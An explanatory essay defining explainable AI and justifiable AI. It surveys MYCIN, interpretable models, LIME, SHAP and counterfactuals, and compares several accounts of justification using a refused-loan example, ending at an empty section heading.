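# Explainable AI and justifiable AI: what the terms mean, and whether explanations matter when a system performs well

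## What does "explainable AI" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people how an AI system reached its output. Many of the most accurate systems use data to learn their own way of distinguishing cases, and the people who build them often cannot say what it is. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, but they still disagree about what an explanation should contain and use the field's central terms in conflicting senses.

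The usual example is a refused loan. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that uses a model to estimate, from an applicant's income, employment, existing debt and credit history, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone whose number is above a threshold it has set. The model's output is only a recommendation and the bank makes the decision, but this distinction does little to help the decision subject, the person the decision is about. If she asks why she was refused, the answer "your score was 0.8" is true but tells her almost nothing.

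### How a model learns, and what its score measures

A model of this kind starts out as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The bank has records of past borrowers' inputs and how each loan ended. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the formula on those records, compares each estimate with what the borrower did, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Whatever rule the finished model follows is contained in the final values of its parameters, and nobody writes down a rule about debts or salaries. A simple model may have five parameters, while a large neural network (the type of model behind most recent AI) can have billions.

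The bank tests the model on records it held back from training, because a formula with enough parameters can fit the training records by more or less memorising them. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past loans, trains the model on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. If the model is right about 1,800 of these, it scores 90%. Performance, in this sense, is how often or how well a system reaches the right result on cases it was not trained on. A bank may give some errors more weight in the score, since lending to someone who defaults costs more than turning away someone who would have paid. Weighted or not, the score compares the model's outputs with the actual outcomes and does not measure how the model produced those outputs.

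Suppose the bank trains two models. One relies on recent defaults, and the other on the applicant's postcode, which happens to correlate with defaults in this bank's records. If both get the same 1,800 held-out loans right, their performance is the same, so we cannot use it to tell them apart. Testing on more of the bank's old records would not help much, because they contain the same coincidental correlation.

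An analyst could understand a model with five parameters by reading its formula, but a model with billions of parameters, or one whose formula belongs to another company, is a black box to her. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines it the same way. A model can be a black box in only one of these senses. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. But according to Rudin, its documentation indicates that people could understand the formula well enough if the company published it. A neural network, by contrast, would remain incomprehensible even if its owner published every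 parameter.

### From MYCIN to machine learning

Explanation was easier when people wrote the rules. MYCIN, a program developed by researchers at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Its advice came from rules that the team had collected from medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print one of them, Rule 009, in both program code and English. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and is a coccus (round in shape), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*, a genus of bacteria. The team had built all of the rules from 60 basic components and given each component an English template with blanks, so the program could turn any rule into a sentence that a doctor could follow.

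In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the program has displayed fourteen questions and now displays another, on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and the findings so far, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then prints Rule 037, which states that if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up one level, to the reason for determining the category. The command HOW moves down instead and shows where an earlier finding came from. For the oxygen finding, the program prints another rule. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number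 of the question the doctor answered.

The WHY and HOW commands used a record of the consultation stored as a tree, which linked each goal to the rules the program had tried in order to reach it. A doctor who typed WHY repeatedly moved up the tree. The answers showed the steps the program had actually taken, not a reconstruction made afterwards.

Explanation was not a primary focus of the project at the start, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that displayed the current rule in code to help him debug the program. At weekly meetings, the group realised that the same display in English would be useful to physicians, and a rudimentary version appeared in the first journal article, in 1973. By the second, in 1975, explanation had become one of the main topics. Hadfield, in *Explanation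 and justification*, quotes the 1975 article on the purpose of explanations, which was to let a physician reject the advice on finding that "a crucial step in the decision process cannot be justified". Almost ten years after the early work, the group surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program. A survey of this kind records what physicians want but does not show that explanations improve their decisions.

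Even a program with readable rules was limited in what it could explain. MYCIN had no access to what its makers call support knowledge, the underlying mechanisms that make a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. It could show a student that gram-negative cocci point to *Neisseria*, but not why. The retrospective also lists several reasons for wanting explanations: understanding the system, debugging it, educating its users, winning acceptance for it and persuading people that its conclusions are correct. These purposes can require different explanations. A programmer looking for a fault needs the true cause of an output, whereas someone who wants a doctor to accept the advice may need only a convincing account.

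The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" came later. It was in use by 2004, when it appeared in the title of a paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, on a training system for the US Army. Tajouri and colleagues credit the phrase to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2016. The 2004 paper took the medical programs as its precedent, because users of military simulations found the behaviour of the simulated units harder to understand as the software became more complex. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes a related tool under the abbreviation XAI. After an exercise, trainees could use it to question simulated soldiers about what they had done.

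DARPA made the phrase the name of a field with a four-year research programme that began in 2017. The slides by Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions that a user should be able to get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?". Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, state the aim as systems whose learned models and decisions end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The word "appropriately" matters because a user who trusts a bad system after reading a good explanation is worse off than before. In a literature review for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) count rule-based systems such as MYCIN as part of the subject, but describe the programme itself as focused on deep neural networks and machine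 learning.

That change of focus altered the problem. As Hadfield puts it, a programmer's choices lie behind every recommendation an expert system makes, so explaining a recommendation means recovering those choices and passing them on. Anyone building a program for MYCIN's task today would probably give a computer thousands or millions of patient records and have it learn which treatments work best in which cases. That program would have no rule like MYCIN's Rule 037 to print as an explanation. This is even more true of the language models behind today's chatbots, which Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) call "undoubtedly black boxes" in *Justifiability and AI*.

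### Interpretable or explainable?

Researchers have responded to black boxes either by building models that people can read or by keeping the black box and adding a second method that explains what it did. They sometimes call the first approach "interpretable" and the second "explainable", but they also use the two words interchangeably.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, deliberately equates interpretability with explainability. It borrows a definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Under this definition, interpretability depends on what the observer can understand, whether that understanding comes from a simple model or from an explanation supplied afterwards.

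Rudin treats interpretability as a property of the model itself. An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it is consistent with what they know about the domain. Most of the field uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates the black box. Babic and colleagues make the same distinction. A report for the European Parliament by Castelluccia and colleagues, summarised by Tajouri and colleagues, uses a third scheme. In it, "transparency" means access to a system's code, documentation and training data, and "explainability" means that somebody supplies meaningful information beyond these. "Interpretability" is so close to explainability that it has no firm definition of its own.

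These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose the bank publishes every parameter of its neural network. Under the European Parliament scheme, the system is now transparent but not explainable. Under Miller's definition it is hardly interpretable, because no observer can work out the cause of a refusal from a billion numbers. Now suppose the bank also sends each applicant a chart of the factors that counted against her. The system is now explainable in the Parliament's sense, and perhaps in Miller's, if the chart leads her to the real cause. The chart makes no difference under Rudin's definition, because the model itself hasn't changed.

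This report follows Rudin's distinction between interpretable models and post hoc explanations, because reading a model itself is different from reading something about it. An *explanation* is an account of how a system reached an output. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow directly. A *post hoc explanation* is produced for a black box by a separate method, after the output. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually did. "Explainable AI" refers to the whole field, including interpretable models. A *justification*, by contrast, is an account of why a decision is correct or acceptable by some standard.

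Interpretable models can look almost too simple to be the product of machine learning. One that Rudin prints predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, and it consists of three rules and a default. The model predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20. Failing that, it predicts one if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, and failing that, if he or she has more than three. In every other case it predicts no arrest. An algorithm, CORELS, found this list by searching for the one that makes the following sum as small as possible:

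share of training cases that the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the search accepts another rule only when that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin notes that without such a penalty, an algorithm may well use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate, which would make the result unreadable.

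A points score is the other common form. In one five-line example, a person gains a point for being 18 to 24 at release, loses one for being 40 or over, and gains more points for various kinds of arrest record. A total of 0 corresponds to a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 to 73.1%. Physicians have written hundreds of such scores by hand, but a computer chose both the items and the points in this one.

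Tajouri and colleagues give a version for the loan:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

Anyone can see from this that, for every applicant, a higher income or a better credit history lowers the score and defaults raise it. Models don't stop being readable at any sharp point, and Rudin herself says that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist. Short formulas suit tables of named facts, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, but they may not suit images. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible, while Babic and colleagues doubt that simple models can replace the large ones used for text and images.

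### Three post hoc methods

The bank's neural network has refused an applicant, and she wants to know why. Three methods of explaining such decisions come up often in the literature. All three can work by feeding inputs to the model and recording the outputs, so nobody needs to understand the network to use them.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's predictions near one case. Tajouri and colleagues apply it to a bank's refusal of a 30-year-old applicant with an income of 1,000, two recent defaults and a poor credit history.

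1. The method makes many slightly altered copies of her record, with a little more income here or one default fewer there.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and notes the score.
3. It fits a short linear formula, a weighted sum, that reproduces those scores as closely as it can.
4. The bank reads the weights of that formula as the explanation.

In the example, the result is 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age. Recent defaults have the largest weight, so the bank tells her that they were the main reason. (The figures are illustrative and assume that the inputs are on a common scale, because otherwise 0.3 times a raw income of 1,000 would swamp the other terms.) LIME keeps the formula short by leaving out some of the inputs, in this case credit history.

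LIME's formula is "local", meaning that it approximates the network only around a particular input. A neural network's scores can rise and fall along a curve as the inputs change, whereas a weighted sum is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Babic and colleagues compare the formula to a line that touches a curve and generally follows it closely only near that point. In their example, the same network judges two applicants, Steve and Stacey, but LIME would find different weights for each. The formula for Steve describes how the network behaves near his inputs. It is not the network itself, and researchers dispute whether it should be called an explanation at all.

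SHAP, or SHapley Additive exPlanations, starts from a different idea. It treats the output as a sum of money and divides it among the inputs. The rule for the division comes from Lloyd Shapley's work of the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how people share what they produce or owe together. Babic and colleagues explain it with a taxi. Alice and Bob share a ride that costs 20 dollars. Alice has the better customer rating, so if she calls the car first it costs 10 dollars, and Bob's joining adds another 10. If Bob calls first it costs 15, and Alice's joining adds 5. What each of them adds to the bill depends on who came first, and the Shapley value deals with this by taking the average over both orders:

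Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 dollars

Bob: (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.50 dollars

The shares add up to 20 dollars. Each passenger pays less than they would have alone, and Bob does not get the benefit of Alice's rating for free.

In SHAP, the passengers are the inputs and the fare is the model's score. An input such as income can't simply be left out, as a passenger can, because the network needs a number in its place. SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. It then measures how much the score changes when the applicant's true income is put in, and averages this change over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. Two inputs have only two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so in practice SHAP estimates each input's share, usually without working through every order.

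Tajouri and colleagues work through an applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. The starting point is the model's average output over all the applicants in the data, which is 0.4. (They label it a "base approval score", but a higher number here means a higher risk of default, so it is the average risk.) Her low income adds 0.2, her defaults add 0.3, and her stable job takes off 0.1:

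0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

This is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. SHAP has divided up the gap of 0.4 between the applicant's score of 0.8 and the average score of 0.4, so it in effect explains why she scored higher than average.

A share is an average over many imagined situations, so the effect of one particular change may be larger or smaller. The defaults account for 0.3, but clearing them would not necessarily bring her down to 0.5. In the taxi example, Alice's share is 7.50 dollars, but if she stays at home the total falls by only 5 dollars, because Bob still pays 15.

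LIME and SHAP both give local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. Analysts can get one from SHAP by averaging the absolute size of each input's share over many applicants, so that positive and negative shares do not cancel out. In the loan example, this gives 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for employment. That ranking would interest a regulator or the bank's engineers, but it would not tell the refused applicant much about her own case.

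A counterfactual explanation states a minimal change to the input that would have reversed the result, which SHAP shares do not show. Rudin gives the standard example of a bank that tells an applicant she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. To find this change, a program repeatedly alters the record and reruns the model until it finds the smallest alteration that brings the score under the threshold. The applicant learns something she can act on, and the bank does not have to reveal its formula, so some people take counterfactuals as an argument for keeping black boxes. Rudin rejects that conclusion.

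A single record will usually have several true counterfactuals. A thousand dollars less debt might reverse the result, and so might a slightly higher income or two more years in the same job. The model does not determine which of these changes is smallest, so somebody has to decide how many dollars of debt count for as much as a year of employment. The answer may also depend on the applicant, since one who can easily find a better-paid job would want a different counterfactual from one who cannot.

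Counterfactuals do fit the way people ask questions. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Miller argues that people who ask "why" nearly always want to know why one outcome happened rather than another. This contrast keeps the answer short. If a program labels a picture as a spider and the user wonders why it did not choose beetle, the explanation only needs to mention the eight legs, not the eyes or wings. But people often leave the contrast unspoken, and the applicant could have any of several in mind. She may want to know why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, why it refused her and accepted her sister, or why it refuses her now when it lent her money two years ago. The statement about 1,000 dollars of debt answers the first question but may not answer the other two.

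### Explaining a language model

The loan model has a handful of named inputs. A language model takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time, so it is less clear what to list as the factors behind an answer. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply the "reasons or principal factors" for a language model's output, which a Canadian bill would have required. In practice, people use "explanation" to mean two quite different things when they discuss language models.

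One kind of explanation is the reasoning that a language model writes out, often before it gives its answer. It reads like an explanation, but it fits neither the category of interpretable models nor that of post hoc methods, because it comes from a black box and usually precedes the result. When MYCIN printed Rule 037, the doctor saw the rule that the program was running, whereas a language model's written reasoning is more output from the same network that produces the answer. The reasoning is faithful if it matches the computation that led to the answer, and a reader can't tell whether it does from how fluent it is.

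The other is the study of the network's internal computations. Researchers record which parts of the network become active in response to a given input, which Hadfield compares to neuroscientists scanning a brain. They can also alter those parts and see whether the output changes. This work is often called "mechanistic interpretability", a name that conflicts with Rudin's usage because nobody can read the models it studies directly. In the terms set out above, it yields post hoc explanations, but unlike those of LIME and SHAP, they are based on the model's internal computations. They are mostly useful to specialists until someone translates them for the person who received the answer.

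## What does "justifiable AI" mean?

"Justifiable AI" means, roughly, AI whose decisions people can defend with good reasons. Even if the bank tells a refused applicant everything that SHAP can show about her score, she may still ask whether the bank was right to refuse her, and more detail about the model may not settle that. Those who use the term agree that the reasons given for a decision need not match the process that produced it. They disagree about what makes a reason good enough and whether the applicant has to be able to accept it.

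### The distinction is older than the name

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls "justifiable AI" a novel term. But the distinction behind it goes back to expert systems such as MYCIN, which could print its rules but not the medical reasons for them. Swartout generalized this point in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). A program can translate its code, or a record of the steps it ran, into English, and the result may adequately describe what it did. But the program usually cannot show why those steps were reasonable unless a programmer has written the reasons in beforehand as fixed text.

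A finished program leaves out the reasons for its steps because it can run without them, and programmers need them only while writing it. Swartout was working on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of the drug digitalis for heart patients. A program like this might lower the dose whenever a patient's blood calcium is high. Its record would show the calcium reading and the smaller dose, but not the reason for the change, which is that high calcium makes digitalis more likely to disturb the heart's rhythm. Fixed text could supply that reason, but it would stay the same if somebody later changed the code. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that created consulting programs as well as explaining them, so it could keep the reasons behind their steps.

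The obvious reader for justifications of this kind was a doctor checking medical advice, but later writers had a wider public in mind. Mueller and colleagues quote Biran and Cotton, who expected in 2017 that justifying AI decisions would "only become more crucial" as systems made more of them autonomously. Mueller and colleagues also summarise the computer scientist Ed Felten's list of social problems that people raise under the heading of explainability. One is complexity, which an algorithm that is easier to explain may help address. Another is injustice, where people may already understand how the algorithm works but want to know how its workings fit a legal or moral code.

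### Reasons that a community accepts

Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, made the argument that turned "justifiable AI" into a rival to "explainable AI". She argues that explanation methods mostly serve the people who build or use AI systems. But when a law grants a right to an explanation, that right belongs to the people affected by the decision, and most of them have little interest in a model's mathematics. They want to know whether the decision was fair, followed the rules for decisions of that kind, and had legitimate grounds.

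Her main example is a refused loan. The rules of the market allow a lender to refuse when it expects the risk of non-payment and the cost of running the loan to exceed the interest. The lender may even decide this by placing the applicant in a category of unprofitable borrowers. So "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification, although it doesn't explain how the lender weighed anything in the applicant's credit history.

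Hadfield contrasts this with grounds that no lender could defend. Anti-discrimination law forbids refusing people because of their race, gender or neighbourhood. Lenders also have an implied obligation to assess each application in good faith and on its merits. A lender would violate it by lending only to people who bribed the loan officer, by letting staff use applications as chips in a poker game, or by using a random number generator to decide whom to refuse.

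On this account, we can distinguish the bank's two equally accurate models. The bank could defend a refusal based on recent defaults but not one based on the applicant's postcode.

Hadfield also imagines putting the loan officer in an MRI scanner while he makes the decision. The scan might correctly show that activity in a certain brain region helped cause the refusal. The applicant would then have a correct causal account of the decision, but no reason for it, good or bad. Hadfield thinks technical explanations of AI systems have the same defect. They include detail that mostly means nothing to the applicant, and they don't connect the decision to any rule about how lenders may decide.

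But she still thinks causes matter when a rule depends on them, such as the rule against refusing people because of their neighbourhood. Before the bank can assure an applicant that her neighbourhood played no part, somebody has to find out whether it did. Hadfield's account therefore reduces what the applicant needs to hear more than what the bank needs to know. Critics dispute how far anyone can justify a decision without investigating its causes.

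A justification also needs someone who can reject it. In medicine, colleagues, hospital review boards, licensing bodies and courts can ask a doctor for reasons and find them inadequate. Hadfield calls such arrangements "normative systems" and wants AI to be subject to them. She and her colleagues have been exploring a licensing procedure that would allow an automated system to be used only if human managers could adequately justify its decisions. She leaves open whether the managers would need explainable AI to do so.

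Babic and colleagues point out that Hadfield's essay is short and gives limited detail on how justifiability relates to these systems. A more basic problem is that a community can have bad rules. Babic and colleagues use slavery to show that everyone in a population could agree on a practice and still be wrong. They are arguing against settling moral questions by counting opinions, but the example is also a problem for any account that treats a decision as justified whenever it fits the local rules. Hadfield has a partial answer, since her normative systems include procedures for challenging the rules.

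### Motivating and normative reasons

Babic and colleagues base their own account on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to act. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moved anyone.

In their example, a man called John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. A donation van is visiting his university, and he knows the transfusion service will test his blood and tell him if he has the disease. His doctor could do the same test, but John can't be bothered to go, so he gives blood.

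John's motivating reason is his wish to find out, together with his belief that donating will tell him. This reason fully explains what he did, and even shows that he chose an effective means to his end. But he knows that donating may put the people who receive blood at risk, and that a test at the doctor's would have avoided this. That risk is a strong normative reason against donating, although it had no effect on him. So we can know exactly why John acted and still conclude that he had no adequate justification.

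There can also be a good reason for an action that is not the reason the person acted. A healthy woman might give blood only to impress a friend. Patients need the blood, which is a good reason to donate, but it is not what moved her. This possibility matters most for justifiable AI, because there may be good reasons for a decision even if they played no part in producing it.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a judge who has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act includes wetlands. Other lawyers will assess her interpretation by asking, for instance, whether wetlands generally connect to rivers and what the drafters intended. Whether she personally wants to protect wetlands doesn't affect how persuasive her interpretation is. Babic and colleagues argue that people should assess AI decisions in the same way. In their view, LIME and SHAP lead people to expect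 a motivating reason but don't provide one, whereas people can look for normative reasons without knowing how the model works internally.

That description of LIME and SHAP is a little odd, because it is not clear that a credit model has motives for them to miss. In Hadfield's example, the activity in the loan officer's brain is different from his motive (perhaps a fear of making a bad loan), and both are different from the reason to refuse, which is that the applicant is unlikely to repay. A SHAP share is more like the brain activity than the motive, since it measures how much an input changed a number. Babic and colleagues themselves say that machines do not in general have motivations that are easy to discern. Their practical conclusion still holds, because even a perfectly faithful list of what raised the applicant's score would not establish that the bank had good reason to refuse her.

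### Reaching a decision and defending it

Górski reaches a similar position from the philosophy of science, which separates the context of discovery (how someone comes to a conclusion) from the context of justification (how they support it afterwards). A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but her colleagues will judge it by the experiments.

Górski applies this distinction to courts. A judge's intuition and personal biases may affect what she decides, but her written ruling has to rest on legal sources. Nobody expects it to describe how her neurons fired or her mind wandered during the hearing. He argues that technical explanations of AI often give the applicant this kind of account, describing the context of discovery when the applicant needs the context of justification.

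His comparison with expert witnesses is more useful for the bank. A Polish court that lacks specialist knowledge calls an expert, much as a bank may buy a score from a credit agency. The court may reject the expert's opinion but rarely does. Even when it accepts the opinion, the judge cannot justify the ruling merely by writing that the expert decided the matter. By the same standard, a bank that writes "the system gave you 0.8" has not justified its refusal.

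Górski wants a justification to contain the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. The guidelines he cites on automated decisions add more specific items, such as which categories of data the company used, why they are relevant, and how it used the resulting profile in the decision. He thinks formulas and numerical weights are no use to the applicant, who needs something she can act on or use to contest the refusal. He therefore argues for a broad reading of the right to an explanation in EU law.

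The parallel with motivating and normative reasons is close but not exact. A judge's written ruling belongs to the context of justification even if its arguments are terrible, whereas a normative reason counts in favour of a decision whether or not anyone writes it down. So a bank can produce a justification, meaning a document that argues for its refusal, without the refusal being justified. A requirement to give reasons only guarantees that the document exists, so we still need a standard for judging whether its reasons are good enough.

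### What makes a reason good enough?

Babic and colleagues consider everyone the system affects, and call it justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for "the distribution of expected benefits and harms" that results from people using it. Their example is a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, the people responsible would have to consider how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They might also hold that race and religion must not count, whatever the consequences.

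In an extreme version, the queue contains 100 patients. The first 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The last 50 are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and Tom is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place. Yet they admit that if the order came from a coin toss, somebody might argue that the procedure was neutral and gave everyone the same chance. They think a random procedure could be right for urgently distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency but would normally be wrong for organs. They do not settle whether a decision should be judged by its process, its outcome or both, and they expect the answer to vary with the context. Whoever applies the definition therefore has to judge what counts as "sufficiently acceptable" in each case.

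According to Tajouri and colleagues, Henin and Le Métayer treat an explanation as a transfer of knowledge from the system to the person, and a justification as a judgement against an external reference such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about a loan. The bank tells the applicant that his debts exceed 45% of his income and that its credit policy, which follows national regulation, forbids lending above that level. He replies that he has just found a permanent job and his income will rise. The bank answers that the rule protects borrowers from taking on too much debt, and that fairness requires it to apply the same standard to everyone. On this definition the bank has justified the refusal, though the applicant may be no more satisfied than before.

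Tajouri and colleagues reject the definition for that sort of reason. They think a justification does not need an external norm, but must seek the agreement of the person receiving it by offering reasons that person can find reasonable. They take this view from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who measured an argument's success by whether it wins over its audience, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described a form of rational discussion in which people look impartially for the best argument.

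They apply this to a letter telling an applicant that her income is below the threshold for safely covering the instalments. The letter is an explanation, but she can reasonably ask why the threshold is set at that level. A justification would add that the policy exists to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot afford, that the bank set the threshold using statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that people just below it can get a different product or a new assessment when their income changes. She may still dislike the outcome, but what matters is whether a reasonable person could accept the reasons.

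Tajouri and colleagues seem to want a justification to depend on both the applicant's agreement and a standard of reasonableness. If the applicant's agreement is enough, a persuasive falsehood can count as a justification, and they concede that an organisation can offer acceptable reasons in place of its true ones. Requiring that a reasonable person would accept the justification calls for a standard that does not depend on this applicant, which partly brings back the external norm. Combining the two may be sensible in practice, but it leaves unclear whether a justification succeeds when an applicant unreasonably rejects a good argument.

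One can also require the person to understand why the decision is correct, that is, why it meets the standards that suit its context. For example, refusing a loan might be correct because the applicant can't afford the repayments. If the bank tells her only that a reliable model recommended refusal, she may believe the refusal was correct without understanding why. An accurate report of the model's inputs may not help her understand either, because the inputs may not include the facts that make the refusal correct. The model might have used the number of times she has moved house, because this happens to correlate with unaffordable debts.

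How much a person needs to understand depends on their role. An officer who has to approve a loan refusal should know the evidence that people with similar repayments often default. The applicant can take that evidence on trust and still see from her own income and bills why the loan would be too large for her.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, whom Babic and colleagues cite alongside Hadfield, propose in *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021) that an organisation should publish the goal it has set for its system, how it measures success, and the evidence that the system achieves the goal. They call this "design publicity". The bank might announce that its model exists to keep defaults below 5% of loans, and publish yearly test results. Outsiders could then object to the goal as well as the results, for example by arguing that a bank should also aim not to turn away people who would have repaid.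 The bank would not have to describe what happens inside the model.

### Justified belief, and justification owed to a person

Some of these disagreements come from two uses of the word "justified". Philosophers call a belief justified when the person who holds it has good grounds for thinking it true. In this sense, a bank manager may be justified in believing that a refusal was right, because the model has a good record on similar cases. In the other sense, the bank justifies the refusal to the applicant, who can examine the justification and reply.

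*Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2022 panel discussion, uses the first sense. Doctors and patients often want to know that a model has passed adequate tests and behaves reliably, and the article equates this with wanting to know that its decisions are justified. Design publicity also mainly provides this kind of justification, because its evidence is about how the system performs across many cases.

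Such grounds can be weaker than they look. Suppose the bank's model gets 1,800 of its 2,000 held-out loans right, so its published accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that it recommends refusing 300 of them, and that 180 of those borrowers defaulted while 120 repaid. The other 80 errors are defaults among the loans that it would have approved. The share of refusals that were right is then

180 / 300 = 60%

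A refused applicant would be mistaken to conclude from "90% accurate" that her own refusal was very probably right. The relevant figure for her is 60%, and the bank can truthfully report its accuracy without disclosing that figure.

If 99% of refusals were right, she would have excellent grounds for believing that hers was one of them. But she still would not know what about her finances made refusal right, so she could not check whether the bank had her income wrong or had overlooked her new job. Conversely, a bank with an unreliable model might send her a clear letter giving reasons that she accepts. The bank would have given her a justification, but she would have poor grounds for believing that its decision was correct.

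Babic and colleagues argue that justification to the person is what matters to decision subjects, such as loan applicants. They don't think every output calls for it, and give algorithmic trading as an exception. Where a decision distributes something scarce and important, such as medical care, people may have a right to a justification. For decisions in between, they suggest giving a justification only to people who apply for one.

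They give several reasons for having such a duty. Anyone who must justify a decision has to give a reason, which other people can then challenge. Having to give one also makes the decision-maker, or society, more likely to stop and think. Giving a reason to someone who has lost out is also a way of respecting her, even if it changes nothing. They acknowledge that an organisation can also use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism, and say that where this is the best defence of the practice, we should reconsider it.

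"Justifiable AI" has a further meaning that belongs with justified belief. Sabine Wehnert uses it in the title of a 2023 paper on language models for legal work, *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*. As Górski describes this usage, it concerns chatbots that retrieve a legal rationale or supporting evidence. If a chatbot states that a contract clause is void and cites a ruling, a lawyer can read the ruling and see whether it supports the statement. She is checking whether an answer is true. There may be no decision subject at all, and nobody has to show that a distribution of benefits is fair. (Whether a machine should write the justification for a decision about a person is a separate and more disputed question.)

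### One refusal, several verdicts

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see when we apply them all to one case. Suppose a loan would bring an applicant's debts to 48% of her income, and the bank's credit policy sets a limit of 45%. She has just found a better-paid permanent job. The bank has published its model's purpose and test results, including those for refusals. Its letter to her mentions only the limit.

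Some months later, auditors find that the bank's records often understate the incomes of people from one ethnic minority, so the bank has been refusing loans to many who could have repaid them. The applicant belongs to this minority, but the figures in her file were correct.

| Account | The refusal when she gets the letter | The refusal after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Justified, if the bank assessed her in good faith | Still justified, if her ethnicity played no part in her own case |
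| Babic and colleagues | Undecided until someone examines the bank's refusals as a whole | Doubtful, because it belongs to a pattern that is hard to defend |
| Henin and Le Métayer | Justified by the 45% limit | Still justified by the limit, though the bank's practice may break a rule against discrimination |
| Tajouri and colleagues | Not yet justified, because the bank has not answered her point about the new job | Harder to justify to her, because she now has a further objection |
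| Górski | Incomplete, because the letter cites a provision without an argument that connects it to her situation | Incomplete for the same reason |
| Understanding what makes it correct | Incomplete until she can see why 48% is too much for her | Unchanged, because the facts about her are the same |
| Loi, Ferrario and Viganò | Justified, if the published evidence covers applicants like her | Open to challenge, if the published goals include equal accuracy for different groups |

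The audit shows the difference between accounts on which justification depends on her case and those on which it depends on the system. Nothing in her file has changed, so a bank that only has to cite its limit can send the same letter again. For Babic and colleagues, the cause of an imbalance matters. In one of their examples, a policy of treating the sickest flu patients leads to Black patients being refused four times as often as white patients. The policy still justifies this if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the clinic is failing to detect illness in Black patients. The bank's understated incomes resemble that failure of detection, so its refusals as a group are hard to defend. It is less clear that this makes it wrong to refuse her, since the bank would have refused anyone with the same debts and income. Babic and colleagues define justifiability for a distribution,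 and they do not say exactly what a fault in the distribution means for a person whom the fault did not affect.

Suppose she would have repaid the loan. The refusal can still be justified on several of these accounts, because the limit applied to her, the bank acted in good faith, and the published results showed that some refusals would be mistakes. If a justification has to show her what made the decision correct, whether the bank can give one depends on what "correct" means. It could mean that the refusal fitted the evidence the bank had that day. But if the standard is whether she would have repaid, the refusal was incorrect, and the bank cannot truthfully tell her what made it correct.

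## Where does "responsible AI" fit in?

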